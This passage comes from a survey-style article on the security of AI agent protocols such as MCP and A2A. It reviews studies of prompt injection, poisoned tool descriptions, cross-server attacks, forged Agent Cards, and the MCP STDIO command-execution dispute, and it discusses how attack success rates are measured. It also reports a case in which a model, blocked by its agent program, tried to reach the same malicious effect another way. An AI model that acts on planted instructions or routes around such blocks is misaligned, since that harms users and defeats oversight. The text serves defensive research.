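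*The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests the SDK problem more directly. It compares A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard in which agents communicate mainly in ordinary language. A2A was run with its official SDK, with the same SDK set to reuse connections, and with a separate library called Python-A2A. The table shows the average time in milliseconds for one agent to hand a simple job to another.

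| Computer | NLIP | A2A, official SDK | A2A, official SDK reusing connections | A2A, Python-A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 | 7.2 | 69.1 | 19.9 | 30.8 |
| Apple M3 Pro | 7.6 | 31.5 | 9.6 | 35.2 |

A researcher who tested only the official SDK on the older computer, the M1, would report that NLIP is more than nine times as fast as A2A. On the newer M3 Pro, with reused connections, NLIP's lead is about two milliseconds. On both computers, the gap between the fastest and slowest of the three A2A versions is larger than the gap between the fastest version and NLIP. These gaps are 49 and 13 milliseconds on the M1, and 26 and 2 milliseconds on the M3 Pro. The ranking of the A2A versions also depends on the hardware, since Python-A2A is faster than the official SDK on the M1 but slower on the M3 Pro.

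Sinha and colleagues also split each measured time into creating the message, connecting and sending. On the M1, connecting took 62.7 of the official SDK's 69.1 milliseconds. The breakdown shows where to look for the cause. Reusing connections cut connection time to under one millisecond, but sending then took longer, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The researchers thank NLIP's working group and plan to publish their code through the NLIP project, so they have an interest in the outcome. To their credit, they ran the test that removed most of NLIP's lead. They did not measure how much slower NLIP would be with login and certificate checks like A2A's. Speed comparisons that ignore this can favour a protocol for leaving out protection.

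The same approach would work for security. If researchers ran the Safety Tech probes on two SDKs for each protocol, all with the same TLS settings, they could see whether security differs more between protocols than between SDKs for the same protocol. Until someone does this, researchers can attribute an observed difference in security only to the particular combinations of protocol, SDK and configuration they tested.

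### Testing some protocols and reading about others

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared A2A and ACP with CORAL, a framework for agent collaboration that handles payments on the Solana blockchain. They used a list of 14 vulnerabilities in authentication, authorisation, integrity, confidentiality and availability. They tested CORAL's official implementation and an ACP implementation built with its SDK, but relied on published research for A2A.

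In the tests, CORAL did not properly check who was connecting to its message gateway or what they were allowed to do, though its design was otherwise sound. ACP's main weakness was that it makes digital signatures on messages optional, and an attacker can alter an unsigned message undetected.

These results show why the A2A column is not comparable with the other two. In their analysis of the designs, Louck and colleagues rate ACP best at preventing tampering because it supports signatures. In their tests, however, messages lost that protection wherever the configuration did not enforce signing. The analysis and the tests thus gave different impressions of ACP, and A2A was only analyzed. Testing A2A might have revealed new flaws or shown that some published ones no longer apply.

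Papers also differ on A2A's transport security. Louck and colleagues describe A2A as encrypting all communication with TLS 1.3, while Du and colleagues mark it as failing on TLS. These findings don't contradict each other, because Louck and colleagues describe the design and Du and colleagues report how an installation responded to attack. But a table that mixed the two kinds of evidence would be misleading.

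Adding up the 14 items would also make the comparison unfair. One item, flaws in smart contracts, applies only to CORAL because the other two protocols have no smart contracts. Another is consent fatigue, the tendency of users to approve requests without reading them, which depends heavily on the application's interface. A total would penalise CORAL for handling payments and could count a badly designed dialogue box against a protocol.

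### Protocols with different jobs

Developers ask most often about MCP and A2A, which are the hardest protocols to compare because they serve different purposes. In the Lisbon example, replacing MCP with A2A would mean turning the flight search into an agent with its own model, which changes much more than the protocol.

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, made exactly this kind of change. He built an application that answers questions about open-source software projects from four public data sources. In the MCP version, one agent uses four tool servers and keeps every result in a single growing text. In the A2A version, a coordinator delegates to four specialist agents, which work in parallel and each keep their own text. Both use Claude Sonnet 4, and each version answered 30 questions five times. (A third version, which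 chooses between the two designs for each question, brings the total to 450 runs.)

MCP answered simple questions faster, in 8.9 seconds against A2A's 19.8. On complex ones, A2A took 45.1 seconds against MCP's 51.8 and processed less than a third as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. These results can help someone choose between the two designs, but they don't isolate the protocol's effect, because the A2A version also has more agents, makes its requests in parallel and gives each model less to read. A developer could divide the work the same way among several agents that use MCP for their tools, and would probably save many of the same tokens. Dobrovolskyi concludes that the protocols complement each other, and notes that his A2A specialist agents could use MCP internally.

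Security comparisons are even less direct. Attackers can poison tool descriptions in MCP and forge Agent Cards in A2A, but neither attack applies to the other protocol, so an overall score for each would average over different attacks. Researchers can still compare the functions both protocols share. For example, they could place the same hostile sentence in an MCP tool result and in an A2A artifact, then deliver each to the same host and model. Any difference in how often the model follows the sentence would come from how the two routes present the text, including any labels the host adds.

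## When an attack succeeds, is the protocol or the model at fault?

One way to estimate how much a protocol contributes to successful attacks is to repeat the same attacks on the same model and tools without it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran this experiment on MCP in *Breaking the Protocol*. They report that the attack success rate doubled from 26.4% without MCP to 52.8% with it, and conclude that MCP's weaknesses are architectural.

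### The same attacks with and without MCP

Their case begins with three features of the December 2024 specification. A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. Through sampling, which has since changed, a server can ask the host's language model to complete a text and can label that text as the user's. The specification also sets no boundary between servers, so one server's output can influence calls to another.

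To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot built a test framework called ProtoAmp, which takes tools from existing benchmarks and wraps them in MCP servers. In the baseline, the agent calls the same functions without MCP. The researchers used the same hostile texts and prompting strategy in both versions, and delayed the baseline calls to match MCP's network latency. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

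Of the 847 scenarios, 312 come from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two benchmarks of prompt injection against agents that use tools. The other 137 are new attacks on features specific to MCP.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 1.53 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 1.83 |
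| One server's output triggers calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 3.11 |
| Text planted through sampling | – | 67.2% | – | – |
| Overall, as published | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 2.00 |

The abstract gives the rise as 23–41%, but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest of the three rises. Elsewhere in the paper, Maloyan and Namiot compare their MCP results with scores published for the original benchmarks and put the rise at 7–15 points. That comparison is weak because the published scores come from other agents, and one is a safety score, where higher is better, rather than an attack success rate.

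The overall success rates, 26.4% without MCP and 52.8% with it, have a smaller problem. Sampling attacks have no counterpart without MCP, so a like-for-like comparison has to exclude them. The plain average of the other three attacks is 26.4% without MCP, which matches the published figure, but 53.7% with it, which doesn't. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same results under the name MCPBench, gives 53.7%. No single weighting of the three shared attacks produces both 26.4% and 52.8%, so the two figures must average over different mixes of attacks. The discrepancy is only about one point, and the rate still roughly doubles with MCP.

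It is harder to explain why MCP would have this effect. The model receives only the text the host gives it, which normally doesn't include the MCP messages. If the tools, hostile texts and prompts were the same in both versions, the model should have received nearly the same words and followed hidden instructions about equally often. The rise of 16.6 points suggests that something else differed, such as the wording around each result or the order of the tool descriptions. Maloyan and Namiot logged the MCP messages, but they don't report comparing the text the model received in each version. Another host might present the same messages differently and get a different result.

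The cross-server result raises the same question. An agent that calls functions directly also puts every tool's output into one text, usually with no barrier between tools, so it isn't obvious why the attack succeeds three times as often under MCP. The researchers also varied the number of servers, with one under the attacker's control, and the success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 78.3% with five. They did not run a baseline that increased the number of directly connected tools, so the rise could come from having more tools rather than from MCP.

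Maloyan and Namiot also added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, telling it never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. The success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. That drop removed a third of the rise over the baseline and required no change to MCP, though they take the remaining 47.2% as evidence that prompts are not enough. They give no result for the same sentence in the baseline, where it might also have helped.

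Maloyan and Namiot's argument about sampling is more convincing. They blame the specification because it let servers use the "user" label and didn't require hosts to distinguish server messages from the user's. None of the three hosts they checked, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, showed the user that a sampling request came from a server. A host could display a warning on its own, but the omission in all three supports their argument, because a rule in the specification would have covered them all.

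### Changing the rules of MCP

Maloyan and Namiot also propose a fix, AttestMCP, which adds rules to MCP. Each server needs a signed certificate that lists its capabilities, and each message carries a code that proves which server sent it. Sampling requests are marked with their origin, and data may move between servers only with the user's permission. AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

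This second measurement of a protocol effect is better than the first in one respect, because both versions use MCP. However, it changes all the rules at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

AttestMCP's certificate and message checks don't explain all of the improvement. If an honest server fetches a web page that contains a hidden instruction, its certificate and message code are still valid, so the instruction reaches the model. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP can't stop malicious content from an authorised server, yet the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 47.8% to 18.4%. The restriction on moving data between servers may explain part of the drop.

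The cross-server result has another problem. The success rate with AttestMCP was 8.7%, and the same figure appears in a separate test of isolation between servers:

| Rule for data moving between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user decides each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to let the user decide by default, but its published success rate matches that of the total ban. If the ban produced that rate, AttestMCP leaves many more tasks unfinished than the proposal suggests. The researchers also assume that users read each permission request carefully, and warn that people who see many of them may simply click "Allow".

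### An experiment with the opposite result

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, also compared MCP with function calling, using 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models. They found the reverse, with attacks succeeding 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.59% with MCP.

The two experiments disagree less than they appear to from their totals. Gasmi and colleagues separate attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, from attacks on the surrounding software, such as malformed data and intercepted calls. Attacks on the model succeeded more often with MCP than with function calling (68.28% against 59%), but attacks on the software succeeded far less often (57% against 87.98%). Gasmi and colleagues attribute the lower rate for software attacks to MCP's separation of client and server. An attacker has to break into a server to change the list of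 tools in MCP, while in function calling it is enough to alter one request to the model provider.

Most of Maloyan and Namiot's attacks work by misleading the model, because their attacker either controls a server or plants text for a server to retrieve. Both teams therefore found that MCP made this kind of attack more successful, by about 9 points in one experiment and 17–42 in the other. Whether MCP looks better or worse overall depends on how many attacks of each kind the researchers include.

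Neither estimate is precise. In one passage, Gasmi and colleagues give success rates for simple attacks of 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP. In another, the rates are 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. Their baseline also varied with the cloud provider. With function calling, attacks on the software succeeded 92.27% of the time through Microsoft's Azure and 84.76% through Amazon's AWS. Part of any measured effect of MCP may therefore come from the alternative that the researchers chose for comparison.

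### Differences, ratios and odds

A protocol may also affect some models more than others. Maloyan and Namiot report results by model only for sampling attacks, where the success rate ranged from 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. Their other results combine the models, so readers can't tell whether MCP made all three more vulnerable or mainly one.

Even with separate results, the answer can depend on the arithmetic. Here are invented figures for two models:

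| | Without protocol | With protocol | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Model 2 | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | 2.11 |

The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Model 1's odds rise from 40/60 to 60/40, a factor of 2.25. Model 2's odds rise from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11.

The protocol does four times as much harm to model 1 as to model 2 when harm is measured by the difference in attack success rates. It does more harm to model 2 when harm is measured by the ratio, because the attack success rate against that model doubles. The odds ratio is almost the same for both models.

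The right measure depends on the question. A company that expects 1,000 attacks will want the difference in success rates, since the protocol would lead to 200 more breaches with model 1 and 50 more with model 2. The ratio is misleading when rates are high, because a rate of 60% can't double. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, but few people find them intuitive. If researchers publish all four success rates, readers can choose which measure to use. In ProtoAmp the choice doesn't affect the ranking of attacks, since cross-server attacks rose most on all three measures.

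### Testing every combination

In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of the factors that might matter. Two protocols, three models and two host applications make 12 combinations, each facing the same attacks. If switching protocols changes the attack success rate by a similar amount with every model and host, the protocol has an effect of its own. If the rate changes only with certain models or hosts, the protocol's effect depends on them, which is called an interaction. In that case, neither the protocol nor the model is solely at fault, because the harm requires a particular pairing of the protocol with a model or host.

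SDKs are hard to include in such a design because an SDK written for MCP can't run A2A. Researchers have to compare SDKs within each protocol, as Sinha and colleagues did for A2A.

Measuring an interaction between protocol and model takes many trials. In the invented example, the protocol raised the success rate by 15 points more for model 1 than for model 2. With 100 independent trials of each combination, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 15 points, so the protocol might affect both models equally. With 400 trials of each, the margin would be about 8 points.

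Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, carried out part of such a design. He combined three agent programs, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes, with five commercial models, and attacked all 15 combinations over A2A. A recorder between the agent program and the model captured everything that passed between them, which let him sort 1,000 cases by what decided the outcome:

- The model recognised the malicious instruction and did not carry it out.
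- The model began to carry it out, then stopped of its own accord.
- The model carried it out, but the agent program blocked the result.
- The attack achieved its aim.

An ordinary attack success rate would count the first three outcomes all as failed attacks, although a defender would respond to each one differently. For example, if the agent program did all the blocking, a company that moved the same model to another program could lose its protection.

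Han found that models refused noticeably more often inside Hermes than inside the other two programs. He also found that labelling text with its source and whether to trust it markedly improved the model's recognition of malicious content. A model's apparent good judgement can therefore come partly from the program around it. Han deliberately tuned the attacks to produce all four outcomes, so his rates don't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. He also used A2A throughout, so the experiment can separate the effect of the model from that of the agent program but can't measure the effect of A2A.

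### The same model alone and inside an agent

If a model's vulnerability were fixed, researchers could measure it once, without any agent, and attribute any further vulnerability to the system around it. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, first alone and then inside a sales assistant made up of six agents. The experiment did not use MCP or A2A.

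Wicaksono and colleagues started with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote each request up to four times to get past the refusal, and succeeded with 15 of them. The researchers then inserted these 15 prompts at 29 points in the sales assistant's work. On average, 57% succeeded when inserted as a message from the user and 40% when inserted as the output of a tool.

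The researchers also took 15 of the requests that had failed against the model alone and rewrote them again, using the assistant's conversation as context. The new versions succeeded on average 46% of the time at points where the assistant was calling a tool and 37% of the time elsewhere. The researchers conclude that some vulnerabilities exist only inside agents and others only in the model alone.

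Both conclusions need a control that the experiment lacks, a repeat of the original test against the model alone. The researchers chose the second group of requests because they had failed once, but some might have succeeded on another attempt. The test inside the assistant also made success more likely by allowing five rounds of rewriting instead of four. Success rates of 37–46% are probably too high for luck to explain entirely, but only a repeat of the original test would show how much it explains.

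Some of the prompts that stopped working would probably also have failed on a second try against the model alone. Wicaksono and colleagues found that prompts developed inside the assistant lost 50–80% of their effectiveness when reused at the same point. The prompts from the first test lost less than that when moved to a different setting, at least as user messages.

The variation within the assistant is better evidence. The success rate of the same 15 prompts ranged from 13% at one point to 87% at another, too wide a range for chance to explain. The model was the same, so the surrounding text must have made much of the difference. If a model has a low attack success rate when tested alone but fails inside an agent, that difference is therefore a poor reason to blame the protocol.

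### Two scripts in place of the model

Testers could also separate the model from everything else by replacing it with each of two short programs. An obedient script would carry out every planted instruction that reaches it, while an immune script would ignore them all and do only what the user asked. Neither script has to understand language, because the tester plants the instructions and can mark them.

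In the earlier example, a flight-search tool contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport number to an outside address. The obedient script attempts the call. If the host blocks it, the system can contain the same mistake by a real model. If the number reaches the outside address, only a real model's judgement can prevent the leak. The immune script never attempts the call, so if the number still gets there, something other than the model caused the leak.

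| Obedient script | Immune script | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Attack fails | Something other than the model stops this attack |
| Attack succeeds | Attack fails | The harm requires a model error, and nothing else prevents it |
| Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | The flaw needs no model error, so a better model will not fix it |
| Attack fails | Attack succeeds | The test may be faulty, or the planted instruction may interrupt a step that the attack needs |

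The second row describes most prompt injections. The protocol and its implementation share the blame with the model, because they allow the harm and the model determines how often it happens.

The rebinding attack on MCP, which no model can prevent, is an example of the third row. It is one of only three transport-layer attacks in the benchmark by Birhan and colleagues, which helps explain why attacks in that category succeeded 73.3% of the time even against Claude Opus 4.7. The duplicate flight ticket would also belong there if the client resends the purchase automatically, although nobody attacks the system in that case.

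The scripts would need little compute, and because they always respond the same way, most tests would need few repetitions. Jiang and colleagues used formal analysis to prove properties of payment protocols, assuming that the agent might do anything. The obedient script would apply a weaker form of that assumption in tests of running software.

A real model can do worse than follow instructions. Han saw cases in which the agent program blocked a malicious action and the model then tried to achieve the same effect another way. A test that uses an obedient script instead of a real model would miss this, because the script makes one attempt and stops. Such a test can show that a system is open to an attack, but it can't prove that the system is safe.

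The scripts also can't show whether a rule or the software implementing it is at fault. To find out, testers would have to run the scripts on several independent implementations. If an attack succeeds against the immune script on one SDK but fails on another, the first SDK is probably at fault. If it succeeds on all of them, testers would next check whether the specification permits the attack or every developer broke its rules. Zheng and Zhang's labels distinguish these two cases.

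Finally, neither script measures how often a flaw would affect a real model. A flaw that the obedient script exposes might affect a current model in half of all attempts or in one of 10,000, and only tests with that model can measure the rate.

### What this means for the A2A attacks

Three of the six attacks by Li and colleagues (cycle overflow, request forgery and script injection) worked every time on LangGraph, which doesn't use A2A. These attacks therefore don't require A2A. But the result can't show whether A2A makes them more likely to succeed, because the success rate without it was already 100%. The researchers also recreated the general pattern of each attack rather than running identical attacks. On LangGraph, for example, request forgery meant passing an attacker's query from a part of the system with few permissions to a part with more.

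Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that securing such systems depends mainly on protocol semantics, partly because the attacks also work on other systems. The same evidence could support the opposite view. If an attack works with and without A2A, the more likely cause is something both systems lack, such as a limit on loops or a ban on fetching internal addresses. A developer can add either one without changing a protocol. Building them into A2A would give every application these protections, which is a reason to put the remedy in the protocol but doesn't show that the protocol caused the problem.

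Blaming the model can also be unhelpful when the attack is request forgery. The user is the attacker, so even the immune script, which does what the user asks, would fetch the internal file. A clever model might refuse, but a network rule that blocks internal addresses works with any model.

Agent Card spoofing is different because its success varied with the model, so the model's judgement matters. But the protocol may still be at fault, because the test left a language model to decide which of several similar cards was genuine. Software can make part of that decision by checking a signature against a known publisher. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) proposes SecCard, a system that validates Agent Cards before a client calls the agent. If such a check rejected the false cards before the model saw them, the differences between models should largely disappear. A result that varies by model can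 therefore be a sign that the protocol leaves the model a decision it should not have to make.

### A design flaw or expected behaviour?

In April 2026, the security company OX Security and the creator of MCP disagreed publicly about a flaw that can arise without any error by a language model. The flaw involves STDIO, which an MCP client uses to start a server on the same machine. The client's configuration contains a command, and the SDK runs it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this design a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP, because an attacker who can change the command can run anything on that machine.

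OX Security's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they entered an ordinary system command in place of one that starts a server. The application returned an error, but the command had already run. They first suspected LangChain, whose software connects GPT Researcher to MCP, but traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code. They say they ran commands on six live services belonging to real companies.

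Anthropic called this expected behaviour. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it is not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO and to state that developers are responsible for securing their code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, citing OX Security, reports that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and leaves developers to check the commands.

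There is a good argument for Anthropic's position, which is that software that starts programs has to be able to run commands, and if an application lets strangers choose the command, the fault is in the application. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) compared this to setting up a web server to erase a disk whenever someone requests a page, which would not be a fault in the web's protocol. Another reader replied that web servers don't come configured that way and usually run with limited permissions.

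OX Security answers that developers are not security engineers and can't all be expected to discover the danger. Its best evidence is how many of them missed it. The company made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects, which led to at least ten registered vulnerabilities rated high or critical. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had tried to protect it by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. Hackaday reports that the researchers got around this with standard options of npx, a permitted program that downloads and runs other programs. Checking the command is harder than it sounds because an approved command like npx can start almost any program.

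The two sides may partly be thinking of different situations. User approval is a reasonable safeguard on a personal computer, where the person who approves the command also bears the risk, but it offers no protection on a public web service, where the person who enters the command may be the attacker.

OX Security estimates 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but these figures don't show how many systems an attacker could take over, because a copy of the SDK is exposed to takeover only if someone untrusted can influence the command. OX Security also has a reason to emphasise large numbers because it sells security products, while Anthropic has a reason to place responsibility elsewhere.

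The language model is not at fault, at least in services like GPT Researcher, where the attacker types the command into a form. The deployment is clearly at fault when a public service accepts commands from strangers. The remaining dispute is whether the SDK should have prevented this and whether the specification should have required it to. That is partly a question of responsibility, which no benchmark can settle. The question is likely to recur, because the July 2026 revision moves more of the enforcement from the protocol to developers, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026).

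To answer the practical part, researchers could give one group of developers the current SDK and another group a version that starts only servers named in a fixed list, then ask both to build the same web application. Both groups would use the same protocol and language model, so any difference in how many applications a stranger could take over would come from the SDK.

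## What does an attack success rate tell us?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which events the testers count as successes and which attempts they count as trials. Any error in the rate carries over into an estimate of the protocol's effect. Shaw audited an existing prompt-injection benchmark in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) and found that both counts can be badly wrong without looking wrong.

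### Which events count as successes

The audited benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to email a supplier's bank details to a stranger, and the user has asked it to email a colleague. An agent that ignores the hidden instruction and emails only the colleague would still count as compromised, because it used the email tool.

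Shaw built a corrected test, ran 258 attacks on two models and scored the same records in two ways. Judged by tool name alone, 56 attacks succeeded (21.7%). When success also required the right details, such as the attacker's address, only three succeeded (1.2%).

Testers also disagree about how far an attack has to get to count as a success. In *LivePI* (2026), a language model judges separately whether the agent took concrete steps towards the attacker's goal and whether it reached the goal, so the same run can count as a success on the first measure and a failure on the second. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of runs that a judge considers unsafe, and *ASPI* (2026) counts a run as a failed attack if the evidence is ambiguous. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

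### Which attempts count as trials

The audited benchmark also used the wrong denominator for its attack success rate. It planted the hostile text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases, so 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent, but it still counted all 43 as trials.

That benchmark had given Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, an ASR of 62.8%. In Shaw's version, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. The drop to 0% is partly due to the new attacks being subtler than the crude text repeated in the old benchmark, so Shaw doesn't claim that the model is safe. The 258 re-scored runs are clearer evidence of measurement error, since only the scoring changed.

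Some models can't be attacked in this way because they can't use tools. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten of Shaw's simple tool tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of calling the tool. Its attack success rate would be close to zero, but Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, with the same attacker, goals and rule for combining attempts. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. For example, an attack that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so success rates of 5% and 92% could describe the same system.

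### Attacks that do unequal harm

An attack success rate counts every success equally. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead grades each run by the most harmful thing the agent did for the attacker. Its seven levels start at no harm and go up through reversible and irreversible changes to the user's own data to effects on outsiders, grants of access, and chains of increasingly harmful actions.

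He applied the scale to 410 runs of AgentDojo. In one test, a filter removed the agent's email tool, and the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 filtered runs, the agent still reached the attacker's address by inviting it to a calendar event. The benchmark checked for an email, so it recorded the attack as failed.

A second defence, which marks text from outside sources, lowered the ASR from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs in the two worst levels rose from one to three out of 50. That difference of two runs could easily be chance, though Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the remaining attacks became more dangerous. Without a defence, the agent did something harmful for the attacker in 35 of the 50 runs, but the benchmark counted only 24 successes. Some attacks had two steps, such as sending data out and then deleting the evidence, so an agent that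 stopped after the first step could do harm without completing the attack.

The order of the levels is a judgement too. Sending a calendar invitation to an outsider ranks above permanently deleting the user's file, and many users would disagree. Publishing the number of runs at each level lets readers apply their own ranking.

### Two defences with the same zero

Even an accurate ASR of 0% leaves open why the attacks failed. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, sorts defences by what they rely on:

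| Level | What the defence relies on | Example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own judgement | A prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content | The attacker persuades the model |
| L1 | Fixed rules | A keyword filter | The attacker rephrases |
| L2 | Facts from outside the model | A check that an action had its stated effect | Someone forges or poisons the data |
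| L3 | A mechanism with a provable limit on one property | A sandbox | The harm stays within the limit |
| L4 | A formal proof for a whole domain | A verified smart contract | The harm lies outside the domain |
| L5 | A guarantee against everything | None, because it is impossible | – |

Yin tested four defences, and two pairs of them, on an agent running DeepSeek-chat. The tests used 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 harmless tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it actually changed something, such as a balance in a ledger. Yin separately recorded how often the model proposed the dangerous action, whether or not the attack succeeded.

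| Defence | Model proposed the action | Action carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening (L0) | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter (L1) | 49.2% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Confirmation gate (L1/L2) | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Parameter sandbox (L3) | 49.4% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Gate and sandbox | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Hardening and filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |

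With the gate, the model proposed the dangerous action about half the time, and the gate blocked it because the platform had no record that the user had confirmed the action. The model can't write to that record. With prompt hardening, the model often tried to call the dangerous tool but left out the details needed to run it, so the zero attack success rate depended on how this model responded to this prompt.

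Yin then let an attacker rewrite the attacks over seven rounds. The keyword filter's ASR rose to 83.3% and the sandbox's to 30%, while the gate and the hardening prompt both stayed at zero. Yin predicts that a stronger attack would break the hardening prompt but didn't manage to break it. The claim that the gate would resist stronger attacks better than the prompt therefore rests on a good argument about how the two defenses work, rather than on a measured difference in ASR.

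AgentDojo's banking tasks provide some support for this. Prompt hardening let through 1.9% of 576 attacks, while the gate and sandbox together let through 0.5%. All three attacks that got past the gate were password changes, which have no recipient for it to check. Yin also found that the gate's structural guarantee covers only the field names someone has listed. The list included "recipient" but not "recipients", so the gate never checked addresses in AgentDojo's email tool. On AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, the gate and sandbox had no measurable advantage over no defence.

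Yin wrote 16 predictions about existing defences before looking up their results, and reports 12 of them. Ten were right. The other two put a defence at the wrong level, and Yin corrected them. The "10/10" in the abstract leaves out those two. The outcome of the remaining four is unknown, so between 10 and 14 of the 16 predictions were right. For four of the ten known to be right, the only evidence is the abstracts of other papers. Five further predictions, about tests with poisoned MCP tool descriptions, were all right.

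### Where the attacks stopped

Han divides outcomes more finely, into the four described earlier. Over the 900 main runs on A2A, the model refused in 50.1%, began and then stopped in 13.8%, complied but met a block from the agent program in 9.1%, and let the attack succeed in 27.0%. The totals differ greatly by program:

| Agent program | Model refused | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
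| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Models refused less often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, yet fewer attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. In one OpenClaw combination, no attack succeeded even though the model complied every time.

Han traced Hermes's advantage to what he calls the envelope layer, the labels that an agent program attaches to incoming content before the model reads it. These labels are separate from A2A's own message headers. In tests with 20 runs per condition, replacing Hermes's label for A2A messages with a neutral one raised the ASR from 0% to 60%. Adding a warning to tool descriptions cut it from 95% to 0%, and adding one to stored memories cut it from 35% to 0%.

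These effects are probably near the upper end, because Han chose the attack and model for which the programs differed most. The A2A result also tests more than a label of origin, because Hermes's original text includes commands not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. The neutral version drops both commands but still names the sender. All 1,000 of Han's cases were attacks, so it's unclear whether the warnings would also make an agent refuse honest requests from other agents.

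### How much can a small number of trials show?

Suppose an attack fails in all 30 of 30 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^30 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095
```

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 9.5%. Each of Han's zeros comes from 20 trials, so the upper bound is 14%. Yang and colleagues found that direct prompt injection never worked on Claude Desktop in 15 trials, which gives an upper bound of 18%.

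Yin's attack success rates of zero come from 360 trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.8% if the trials were independent. But there were only 30 scenarios. If all 12 versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is 9.5% again.

Repeating the same case causes the same problem at higher rates. Take a benchmark like that of Liu and colleagues, with 32 cases run five times each, and suppose the ASR is 50%. The standard error is:

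```
all 160 runs independent:       √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.040
runs of one case always agree:  √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32)  ≈ 0.088
```

The 95% margin of error is about 8 points in the first scenario and 17 in the second. Real benchmarks usually fall in between. Testers can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing test cases at random from their results, keeping each case's five runs together.

An attacker's chance of success over several tries also depends on how often repeated runs of the same case agree. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker with five tries succeeds at least once in 97% of cases. If runs of the same case always agree, five tries still succeed in only 50% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in a test with 100 harmful prompts. Making the model's word choice more random left the average one-try ASR mostly unchanged but greatly changed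 how the chance of success varied between prompts.

Comparing defences takes still more cases. Shaw calculates that 62 attacks per defence are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ASR from 60% to 35%. Only one of 43 attacks succeeded against the newer of his two models, GPT-5.6 Terra, when it had no defence, so a test of that size couldn't show which defence was best. All of these calculations account only for chance, so they put no upper limit on the success rate of attacks that the testers didn't think of.

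### When the oracle is wrong

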